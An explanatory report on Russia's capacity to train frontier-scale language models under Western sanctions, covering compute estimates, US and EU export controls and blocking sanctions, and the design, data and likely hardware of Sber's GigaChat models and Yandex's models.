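# Russia's ability to train frontier-scale AI under sanctions

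## What counts as frontier-scale training, and what do the sanctions on Russia block?

A handful of Russian companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two best known are Sber, a state-controlled bank usually called Sberbank abroad, and Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. In November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, a model with 708 billion parameters that anyone can download. By then the United States, the European Union and their allies had forbidden the sale of advanced computer chips to Russia for more than four years, in response to its invasion of Ukraine.

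Whether Russia can train models as large as those of the leading American and Chinese laboratories depends mostly on how much computing power it can use, so answering the question requires a numerical benchmark. It also requires a fairly exact account of the sanctions, which are separate measures imposed by different governments. Some block the sale of chips, some block payment for them, and some apply only to particular buyers.

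### What a training run consumes

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. Ordinary processors would take far too long, so developers use AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, the amount provided by one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

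Training for longer can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. A developer with half as many chips can train for twice as long, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. But it also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a rival who starts later with better ones will finish with a better model. This limit is soft, since Epoch AI's range runs from about six to fourteen months and a developer can add new chips partway through.

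The chips need electricity for computing and cooling. Training also requires text, mostly from the public web, books, computer code and other models. It requires engineers too, partly because large clusters fail often. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 145,000 would be interrupted about every twenty minutes. Operators have become better at handling such faults, but a developer who cannot get spare parts or help from the manufacturer can do less with the same number of chips.

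### The compute rule

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for a run is its training compute, and for pretraining a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

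Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. The rest add no arithmetic for that token. A total parameter count such as GigaChat 4's 708 billion is therefore a poor guide to training compute without the number of active parameters and training tokens. For example, under the rule, a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or 4.5×10^24 FLOP, whether it had 100 billion parameters in total or a trillion.

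The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which most developers now use after pretraining. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Every token of every attempt takes compute. This used to be a small addition, but when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it described reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. The rule also leaves out failed runs, the many small experiments a developer uses to settle on a design, and the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If the developer downloads that other model free from a foreign laboratory, it also benefits from the compute used to train the model, but that compute isn't counted in the developer's own total.

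The rule gives a minimum for the compute a developer used. For a model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, it can easily be too low by a factor of two, so comparing a figure from the rule with an estimate of another model's total can be misleading.

### A yardstick for the frontier

The leading laboratories rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is a reasonable yardstick for frontier scale. The hypothetical model above would use just under 1% of that compute.

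To turn the figure into chips, one needs the speed of a chip and the share of that speed that a real run achieves, which engineers call utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision that developers have most often used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run cluster. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 then delivers

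10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.5×10^21 FLOP

and 5×10^26 divided by this gives about 145,000 H100s. The answer is at least of the right order, since xAI has said that it trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

The number of chips needed depends on the assumptions. Extending the run to nine months reduces it to about 54,000. A less skilful team that achieved 30% utilisation would need about 193,000 for the 100-day run. Lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs at up to twice the speed, could reduce the number considerably for a team able to make it work. None of these adjustments reduces it to a few thousand. With 10,000 H100s, the run would take about four years.

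Epoch AI's figures for the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, allow a rough estimate of the power and capital the yardstick run would need. The site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, or some 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At those rates, 145,000 H100-equivalents would need around 230 megawatts and a little over $7 billion in capital, and a 100-day run would use about 0.55 terawatt-hours of electricity. These estimates are based on a site with newer chips and American prices, and a buyer under sanctions would pay more. New Carlisle could complete the yardstick run in about three weeks using the whole site.

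The yardstick of 5×10^26 FLOP goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would be nearly ten times the yardstick. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they are, so the largest known run may not be the largest. A country that reached 5×10^26 FLOP now would match the frontier of mid-2025.

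### The American export controls

*Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) sets out the central restriction, which took effect on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule and administers export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to a country without a licence. The Bureau's control list sorts goods into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and the rule required a licence to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9. Category 3 covers electronics, including chips, and category 4 covers computers. The Bureau reviews applications under a "policy of denial", so in practice it refuses them.

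It allows some exceptions, for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian need, and provides for case-by-case review of applications for the Russian subsidiaries of companies from friendly countries. Companies headquartered in Russia do not qualify for this review. The licence requirement also applies to transfers inside Russia, so a firm that already holds a controlled server cannot lawfully pass it to another Russian firm without a licence.

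The most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only American exports would have done little. The Bureau therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to foreign-made goods that meet two tests.

- The first concerns how the item came into being. It must be the direct product of American software or technology in categories 3 to 9 of the control list, or come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product.
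- The second concerns where the item is going. Someone in the transaction must know that it is bound for Russia, or that it will go into a part or piece of equipment that Russia makes or receives.

Chip designers everywhere depend on American design software, and chip factories on American machines, so almost every advanced AI chip passes the first test. The law still applies when the chip changes hands abroad, so a trader in a third country who knowingly sends it on to Russia needs an American licence and will not get one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Broad New Export Controls Imposed on Russia* reproduces a statement by Thea Rozman Kendler, then the senior US official for export controls, who expected the rule to restrict most foreign products made with sensitive US technology.

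The Bureau exempted 32 countries from the foreign product rule because they had promised similar controls. These were the members of the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Taiwan was not on that first list, so the American rule applied directly to its factories.

The second test is the weak point because it depends on knowledge, and a dealer several steps away from the final buyer may have none, or claim to have none. This weakness lets in gray imports, which are goods that arrive through third countries without the maker's consent.

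In April the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022) extended the licence requirement to every item on the control list. This changed little for AI chips, because the requirement had covered categories 3 and 4 from the first day. It mattered more for machine tools and materials, which are in the lower-numbered categories.

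The controls also restrict the repair of chips already in Russia, since spare parts need a licence just as new chips do. A long-standing general prohibition in the same regulations forbids anyone to service, finance or resell an item that they know was exported illegally, which rules out lawful repair of smuggled hardware. The February rule lets American suppliers send software updates to civilian users in Russia, but only to subsidiaries or joint ventures of companies from the United States or a partner country, and Sber is neither. A separate exception covers products with encryption, which include much data-centre equipment, but it excludes state-owned enterprises, and the Russian state owns just over half of Sber. American export law generally does not cover software published for anyone to download, including PyTorch, the open-source toolkit in which researchers write most AI models.

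The controls have two other gaps. They do not apply to what the regulations call deemed exports, such as showing controlled technology to a Russian citizen who works in California, so they did not force Russian engineers out of foreign laboratories. The second gap is rented computing time. The controls govern the movement of goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department has long held that renting out time on a machine that stays where it is does not count as an export.

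### The chipmakers and the European Union

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and closed its Russian office that autumn. In August 2022 the US government told the company it would need a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, and Nvidia replied that it had no customers in Russia. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, had halted deliveries to Russian customers within days of the invasion. Russian firms therefore also lost the manufacturer they had relied on to make processors of their own design.

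Both firms chose to withdraw and could reverse that decision, but they could not lawfully resume selling advanced chips to Russia while the export controls stand. The withdrawal also meant that Russian buyers lost warranties, replacements for faulty parts, and support from the manufacturers' engineers.

On 25 February 2022, the EU amended its existing sanctions law, Regulation 833/2014. The amended law forbids selling or supplying dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) and many advanced technologies, including electronics and computers, to anyone in Russia. It also covers related technical assistance and financing, so a European firm may not repair a listed server in Russia or lend money to buy one. The EU later banned IT consultancy for Russian companies in October 2022 and certain AI and high-performance computing services in October 2025. The 2025 restriction comes closer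 than any American export rule to banning the rental of the computers themselves.

European sanctions of this type lapse unless the member states renew them every six months. In December 2025 the governments extended them to the end of July 2026, and another extension of the usual length would carry them to the end of January 2027. Each renewal must be unanimous, so a single government can block it. The American controls do not depend on a recurring vote of this kind.

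### Blocking sanctions and the threat to foreign banks

Export controls restrict the sale of goods to any buyer in Russia, while blocking sanctions freeze a named party's assets and forbid dealings with it, whatever it wants to buy. The US Treasury, which administers blocking sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), first cut Sber off from American correspondent accounts, which foreign banks use to make payments in dollars. In April 2022 it blocked the bank outright. The block also covered subsidiaries abroad. OFAC's *General License No. 26*, from the same month, gave companies until 12 July 2022 to wind up their dealings with Sber's subsidiaries in Kazakhstan and Austria, and with any firm in which those subsidiaries owned half or more.

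The sanctions on Sber, which develops AI models, block transactions that the export controls don't cover. No American company may sell Sber cloud computing, software support or anything else, and an American bank that handles a dollar payment for Sber must freeze the payment. The EU cut Sber off from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, in June 2022 and froze its assets the following month.

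The block on Sberbank is still in place. OFAC's *General License No. 115D* allows companies to do business related to civil nuclear energy with certain banks, including Sberbank, until 18 December 2026. They would not need this permission if the general ban had been lifted.

Blocking sanctions bind Americans and transactions that touch the United States, so they don't reach a seller in Dubai or Shenzhen who takes payment in yuan or dirhams. The United States therefore targeted the sellers' banks. An executive order of December 2023 allows the Treasury to punish a foreign bank for handling significant transactions connected with Russia's "military-industrial base", by closing its dollar accounts in the United States or blocking it altogether. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that base to include everyone blocked under the main Russia order, including Sber. From then on,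 a Chinese bank could lose its access to dollars for clearing Sber's payment for servers, even if the transaction involved no dollars or Americans.

The force of this threat depends on whether banks believe it. OFAC (2026) restated it in guidance of 11 June. According to the guidance, foreigners generally don't risk sanctions for transactions that an American could make without a specific licence, and the Treasury remains focused on sanctions evasion and on third-country support for Russia's military-industrial base. A shipment of AI chips to Sber would need a specific licence and would fall within the Treasury's focus.

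The American rules are weakest on cloud rental. Since September 2024 they have barred Americans from providing anyone in Russia with IT consultancy, or with support and cloud services for business management and industrial design software. Training a language model on rented chips fits neither description well. Sber cannot rent from an American provider because it is blocked. For a Russian company that is not blocked, the provider's caution or the difficulty of paying is more likely to prevent a contract than a rule that plainly forbids it.

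| Measure | Purchase | Payment | Repair | Software support | Cloud rental | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Blocks it, including foreign-made chips | Bars financing of goods known to be illegal exports | Blocks parts and servicing | Blocks controlled software, leaves published software free | Mostly leaves it open | In force |
| Nvidia and TSMC withdrawal | Ends direct sales | No effect | Ends warranty and maker's repairs | Ends direct help | No effect | Export controls rule out a return |
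| EU bans on goods and services | Blocks it | Bars financing of listed goods | Blocks technical assistance | Blocks IT consultancy | Restricts AI and high-performance computing services | In force if renewed in July 2026 |
| US blocking of Sber | Blocks all American sellers | Blocks dollars | Blocks American firms | Blocks American firms | Blocks American providers | In force |
| US threat to foreign banks | Indirect | Deters banks in third countries | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | In force, at the Treasury's discretion |
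| US ban on IT services | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks consultancy and some support | Covers business and design programs only | In force |

### Washington's course in 2026

On 7 August 2026 the Senate passed a sanctions bill named after Lindsey Graham, the senator who wrote it and who had died in July. ComplexDiscovery's *Senate Passes Graham Sanctions Act Shifting Russia Pressure from Policy to Statute* explains that the bill would turn much of what presidents do at their own discretion into a legal duty, including imposing full sanctions on Sberbank within 30 days. President Trump signed it in mid-September, and the American measures looked set to become much harsher. But on 16 October, two days before the sanctions were due to begin, he waived many of them, as Singh and Ward (2026) reported in *Trump waives many Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they were to take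 effect*.

Grozoubinski (2026), in *The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled*, went through the act section by section and concluded that the president had waived every part with any practical effect. Two of those parts bear on AI. Section 103 would have imposed sanctions on any entity that conducted "significant transactions" with Sberbank, which would have exposed chip sellers and their banks. Section 107 would have barred American firms from selling services to Russia, and on that reading it would have closed the gap in cloud rental. The waiver suspended these additions but did not repeal the export controls, which rest on separate law, or the executive orders that already blocked Sber.

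The US has eased some sanctions, but on other goods. On 9 October the Treasury issued a licence for trade in Russian diesel that runs to 7 April 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US eases Russian diesel sanctions after Trump-Putin deal*. Enforcement against payment channels continued. A week earlier, Washington had blacklisted A7, a Russian payment platform, over alleged sanctions evasion, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Blacklists Russia’s A7 Payment Platform Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion* (2026). Britain is also still adding names. In its *Sanctions Notice* (2026) of 2 December, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office added 17 to its Russia list, including a company in Yekaterinburg that it accuses of supplying goods or technology that could help destabilise Ukraine.

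A peace settlement could change all of this quickly, and American policy has been too erratic to forecast reliably. Washington's commercial offers to Moscow give some idea of what might come first. *US shifts Russia strategy amid Ukraine peace push* (The News International, 2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, describes them as ventures in energy and aviation. Moscow showed little interest, and by late November the White House had postponed them.

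## What has Sber trained with GigaChat?

GigaChat is the name of both Sber's counterpart to ChatGPT and the family of language models behind it. Sber opened the chatbot to testers in April 2023, about a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, so it has released every model in the family under sanctions.

An early version of GigaChat relied on ruGPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that Sber published in July 2023. Sber said it trained that model on 512 Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, for about 45 days, and then on 200 of the newer A100s for about 20 days. It could have bought all of these chips legally before the invasion. Sber has published a good deal about the design of its later models but very little about the chips used to train them.

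### From closed models to open ones

In 2024 and early 2025 Sber did not release its strongest models for download. Customers could use GigaChat Lite, Pro and MAX only over the internet. When Sber updated MAX in November 2024, it also made the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, more efficient, according to prog.world's *GigaChat MAX*. Tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to break Russian words into many tokens. A model does the same arithmetic for every token, so Russian text takes less computation to process when it is split into fewer of them.

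The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes how Sber trains models in more detail. It covers GigaChat-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, about 3.3 billion of which are active for each token. In the team's experiments, this design trained twice as fast as conventional models of similar size, such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The team reports a training run of 9.5 trillion tokens, but also 8,000 steps of about 16 million tokens each, which comes to only 134 billion. The larger figure is probably right, because the team's breakdown of the training data adds up to 8.3 trillion tokens. The step count looks like a misprint. Sber then used another 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly a sixth of the project's total, to teach the model to handle longer texts. It found afterwards that a few thousand steps would have been enough, so most of that extra training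 was unnecessary. Teams make mistakes like this when they do something for the first time, but the wasted computing matters more when chips are scarce.

In November 2025 Sber released a far larger flagship model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, and began giving its flagship away. The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. Its context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is about 131,000 tokens. Sber's engineers call the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" in their notes for developers, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had published V3 and a detailed description of its design in December 2024.

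GigaChat 3.1 Ultra followed in March 2026. It was the same size, but its context length had doubled to 262,144 tokens, according to immers.cloud, a server rental company. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, lists a training stage that the preview lacked, direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better of two answers to the same question.

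Sber released its next flagship, the smaller GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026. It has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, and a redesigned attention mechanism. According to the model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the main addition to the later stages of training was reinforcement learning.

Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, its annual conference in Moscow. The model has 708 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active, and a context length of just over a million tokens. Sber raised its pretraining target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026), an article based partly on Sber's technical report. Under the compute rule, the additional tokens and active parameters mean about 2.7 times as much pretraining compute as for 3.5 Ultra. GigaChat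 4 can either answer at once or reason at length first, whereas the previous generation needed a separate model for each.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Context length | Base model published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B | Paper in June 2025 | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 131,000 | Yes |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Unclear | 131,000 | No |
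| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Unclear | 262,144 | None listed |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | About 11 trillion (target) | 262,144 | Yes, with checkpoints |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | About 20 trillion (target) | 1,048,576 | Yes, with checkpoints |

The token counts for GigaChat 3 and 3.1 are uncertain. immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* lists a dataset of more than 20 trillion tokens for the preview, which is hard to reconcile with a target that only reached 20 trillion a year later. Sber may have collected more text than it used, or the figure may be wrong.

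All five models carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them. But the smaller version of GigaChat 4, with 37 billion parameters, is licensed only for non-commercial use by individuals, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026). In early 2025 Sber did the reverse, making the small model free and keeping the large ones closed. One possible reason for the change is that few outsiders have the hardware to run the flagship, so Sber would lose few customers by giving it away, while a company could run the small model on a single H100. Faisal also notes that Americans should check the sanctions rules before downloading either model, since Sber is under blocking sanctions.

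### How the designs save compute and memory

Most of the technical changes since GigaChat 3 are meant to use each chip more efficiently. Expert routing and 8-bit arithmetic reduce the chip time needed for pretraining. Predicting several tokens at once and changing the attention mechanism mainly save memory and time when the model runs. This also helps with training, because the model has to generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning.

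A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through all of them. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, then a second step, which contains most of the parameters, processes each token by itself. In most of GigaChat 4's layers, expert routing splits this second step into 256 separate blocks called experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. A small component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token. The token passes through the shared expert and the eight with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs.

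Each token therefore uses about 6% of the parameters, and pretraining takes roughly a seventeenth of the compute it would take if every token used all of them. But all 708 billion parameters have to stay in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. At eight bits (one byte) per parameter, they take up about 708 gigabytes, and one H100 has 80. Sber suggests running the model on two servers with eight H100s each.

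To compute attention, a model stores a set of numbers for every token it has processed and uses them when processing later tokens. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. GigaChat 3 added multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of these numbers, so the cache grows much more slowly.

In GigaChat 3.5, Sber replaced the attention step in some layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Such a layer keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of a list of them. With each new token, it erases part of the summary and writes something new, so the work per token stays the same however long the text is. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, and a model built only from such layers tends to be bad at finding an exact passage far back in a document. Sber therefore kept compressed attention in the remaining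 layers. According to the model card, the hybrid needs about a quarter as much KV cache per token as 3.1 Ultra.

By Faisal's count, 48 of GigaChat 4's 64 layers use Gated DeltaNet and the other 16 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so at the end of a million-token text, each layer makes a million comparisons per new token. DeepSeek's method first scores the earlier tokens, which takes little computation, and then makes the full comparison only with the most relevant ones. DeepSeek selected 2,048 tokens when it introduced the method in 2025. Unlike linear attention, sparse attention saves arithmetic more than memory, because the model still has to store all the earlier tokens, any of which may be selected later.

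Training in FP8, an 8-bit number format, halves the memory each number takes up compared with the usual 16 bits. On an H100 it also allows up to twice as many operations per second. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and rounding errors can build up over a long run until training fails. To reduce this risk, developers rescale blocks of numbers to fit the narrow range and do the most sensitive steps at higher precision. Sber moved to FP8 gradually, using it for DPO in 3.1 Ultra and for every stage of training in 3.5 Ultra.

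GigaChat 3 and 3.5 can speed up text generation by producing more than one token at a time. A model normally runs through all its layers to produce a single token, and much of that time is spent fetching parameters from memory. GigaChat 3 has a small extra component that predicts the token after the next one. The main model can check that prediction in the same pass in which it produces its own next token, so a correct prediction adds a token in almost no extra time. GigaChat 3.5 has two of these components. By Sber's measurements, one makes generation about 1.5 times as fast, and the two together make it up to 2.2 times as fast.

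### Which ideas are Sber's own

Nearly all of these techniques come from published work, much of it Chinese. Google researchers described the basic form of expert routing for language models in 2017. DeepSeek added a shared expert and divided the experts into many small ones, and *GigaChat Family* credits it for both changes. DeepSeek V3 also has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them plus one shared expert. DeepSeek invented compressed attention and sparse attention too, and V3 was the first very large open model whose developer documented training it in FP8 and having it predict an additional token.

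Gated DeltaNet is an exception, since it came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Sber calls its hybrid "self-designed", which is true only in a limited sense. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already published Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that combines a close relative of Gated DeltaNet with DeepSeek's compressed attention. It has three linear layers for each ordinary one, the same ratio as GigaChat 4. In its announcement of 3.5 Ultra, the GigaChat team claims more narrowly that its model was the first open hybrid of the two methods with hundreds of billions of parameters.

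Training such a hybrid at that size takes substantial engineering, which makes up most of Sber's own contribution. The team reports running more than 1,500 experiments. It also wrote its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a chip, for training in FP8. Large models tend to push most of their signal through a few tokens or features, which can make training unstable. To counter this in 3.5 Ultra, the team added adjustable gates that scale the signal up or down. The gates start at a value close to 1 so that they barely disturb the model early in training.

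Sber also modified DPO, a standard training method, after it worked badly on the company's small 2025 model. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in likelihood between good and bad answers, which the model can do by making the bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely. The team found that this led to invented facts and instability, so it changed the formula to give more weight to making the good answer more likely.

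Dependence on published Chinese designs is not much of a weakness under sanctions. Export controls don't stop Sber from reading papers, and DeepSeek also had strong reasons to economise on chips, because the United States restricts their sale to China too. However, Sber does depend on Chinese laboratories continuing to publish.

### The training data

Sber trained GigaChat-A3B mostly on text from the public web. The team filtered Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, down to 4.4 trillion tokens, of which 64% were English and 26% Russian. It added 630 billion tokens from books, academic articles and similar sources, and 230 billion tokens of computer code. The model went through the code almost six times during training but saw the average web page little more than once, a sign that the team did not have enough code.

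Sber has greatly increased the share of synthetic text in GigaChat's training data. GigaChat-A3B was trained on 81 billion synthetic tokens, about 1% of its total. GigaChat 3 was trained on about 5.5 trillion, nearly seventy times as many. If its pretraining was about as long as the later 11-trillion-token target, half of its pretraining text was generated by other models. The synthetic text included questions and answers based on real documents, comments inserted into texts, and millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions.

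For 3.5 Ultra, the team again used language models to filter Common Crawl and collected code in more than 600 programming languages. According to Antipov, GigaChat 4's data came mainly from the web, code, electronic documents and mathematical problems, and included Chinese, Arabic, French, German, Japanese and minority languages of Russia.

### Did Sber train the models from scratch?

A model counts as trained from scratch if its developer pretrained it from random starting values. In continued pretraining, the developer instead downloads an existing model and trains it further on new text. This can take a small fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch, so a continued version of DeepSeek V3 would be little evidence of how large a training run Sber can manage.

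Sber states in its developer notes for GigaChat 3 that it used no third-party weights (the values of a model's parameters), and AI-Radar reports that the 3.1 models are not a "DeepSeek fine-tune". GigaChat 3 does resemble DeepSeek V3 in size, with 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, against 671 billion and 37 billion. RockTalk's conversion for Apple computers, *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B — MLX 4-bit*, shows that the 10-billion-parameter version of GigaChat 3.1 also runs on program code written for DeepSeek V3. But that code only specifies the calculations and works equally well with any parameters of the right shape, so the compatibility is evidence of a shared design, not of where the parameters came from.

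Some details make copying unlikely. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 64 layers and DeepSeek V3 has 61, so Sber could not have copied the whole model unchanged. The evidence is stronger for 3.5 Ultra. If the GigaChat team is right that nobody had released a hybrid of this kind at such a size, there was no foreign model to copy. These details do not quite rule out copying, because a developer can add layers to an existing model, or convert its ordinary attention layers into linear ones and retrain them.

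Anyone can test more directly whether GigaChat 3 was derived from DeepSeek V3 by comparing their weights, since both are public. Models trained from different random starting values end up with essentially unrelated weights, even if they share a design and training text, while a model derived from another usually remains measurably similar to it. In July 2025 an anonymous group used this kind of comparison to argue that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Sber would therefore have taken a considerable risk of exposure if it had passed off DeepSeek's weights as its own.

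Sber has also released base models and checkpoints. A base model is the result of pretraining, before the developer turns it into a chatbot, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. For the GigaChat 3 generation, Sber published a base version of only the small model, according to its release list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025). The list for the next generation, ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*, includes both the 432-billion-parameter base model and training checkpoints. Sber also released a base model and training checkpoints for GigaChat 4.

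Checkpoints let outsiders follow a model's progress during training. A model that started from random values should produce gibberish at first, then plausible words, and much later correct answers. If the earliest checkpoint already writes fluent text, either the developer started from somebody else's model or it saved the checkpoint late. This test of whether Sber trained its model from scratch therefore depends on how early in training it saved the first checkpoint it published.

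Few people seem to have examined the weights. Not long after the release, Hugging Face had counted 8 downloads of the 3.5 Ultra checkpoints, against 552 of the main chat version, although its counter can miss some downloads. An outside user who compressed the weights for *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* describes the same arrangement of experts and attention layers as Sber does, which confirms the design but not the origin of the weights.

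Examining the weights cannot show which models wrote the synthetic text. Sber's card for 3.1 Ultra describes 5.5 trillion tokens of it without naming the models that produced them. If some of those models were Chinese or American, GigaChat also benefited from the compute used to train them. The GigaChat team does have access to foreign models, since it used one from the Chinese company MiniMax as a judge when it compared 3.5 Ultra with rivals. Under the usual definition, a model trained on such text still counts as trained from scratch. The weights also cannot show which chips Sber used, where they were, or how many training attempts failed.

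Sber probably pretrained these models itself. The evidence is strongest for 3.5 Ultra and GigaChat 4, because of their unusual design and the published checkpoints. The evidence for GigaChat 3 and 3.1 depends more on Sber's own claim, though others could check it.

### Hardware and cost

Sber's model cards for 3.1 Ultra and 3.5 Ultra don't mention training hardware, and the H100s in Sber's instructions for GigaChat 4 are for running the model. However, the GigaChat team wrote some of its FP8 kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own chips. The H100 was the first of Nvidia's main training chips that could do arithmetic in FP8, and the A100s that Sber used in 2023 cannot. Sber therefore most likely trained 3.5 Ultra on H100s or something newer. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia before it shipped the first H100, so Sber must have obtained the chips through intermediaries or rented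 them.

The only public figure for the cost of GigaChat 4 comes from outside the company. Three days before the release, unnamed experts put the cost of developing it at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or very roughly $50 to $75 million, according to *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), an article in the business daily Vedomosti. The figure is hard to interpret because "development" could include buying chips or leave it out.

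By a rough calculation, the sum could cover the final training run on rented chips. Under the compute rule, training a model with 41 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 5×10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the yardstick run. That would require around 1,400 H100s for 100 days, or fewer if FP8 training achieved its full advantage. immers.cloud charges $37.37 an hour for a server with eight H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s. At that price the run would cost about $16 million, or 1.3 billion roubles, leaving at least two thirds of the estimate for salaries, data, experiments and later training. Buying 1,400 H100s at the $50,000 per H100-equivalent of Amazon's data centre in Indiana would cost about $70 million, nearly the whole sum, before adding the premium that buyers under sanctions have to pay.

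## What have Yandex and other Russian developers trained, and how much rests on Chinese models?

Yandex published its first very large language model, the 100-billion-parameter YaLM-100B, in June 2022, four months after the invasion. Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 A100s, using 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text, according to AlphaNeural, a site that hosts open models. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the run would have used about 6×10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of the yardstick run.

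Yandex has not described a much larger pretraining run since then. It has trained several small models from scratch, but it built the large model behind its 2025 assistant on a model from Alibaba, a Chinese internet company whose Qwen models anyone can download.

### From YandexGPT to Alice AI

In 2023 Yandex added a new model, YandexGPT, to its voice assistant, Alice. It published little about how it trained the early versions. When Yandex launched YandexGPT 4 in October 2024, it said the model gave better answers than the previous generation in 70% of cases and could handle about 60 pages of text, but it did not disclose the parameter count, the number of training tokens or the starting weights. Sber's engineers complained in *GigaChat Family* that both YandexGPT and Cotype, a model from the telecoms group MTS, lacked transparency about training and design. Cotype is therefore of little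 use as evidence of what Russian companies can train.

Yandex disclosed more about YandexGPT 5 Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model that it opened in February 2025. The model's listing, *yandex/YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025), reports 15 trillion training tokens, 60% of them from web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. In a second stage, Yandex used another 320 billion tokens of higher-quality text and extended the context length to 32,000 tokens. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper from the rival developer T-Bank, describes the model as fully pretrained. All 8 billion parameters are active, so the compute rule gives about 7×10^23 FLOP.

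Yandex also sold a larger model, YandexGPT 5 Pro. Yandex Cloud's *YandexGPT API* advertises that the model beats its predecessor in 67% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how Yandex trained it. Yandex may well have started from foreign weights, as it did with its next large model.

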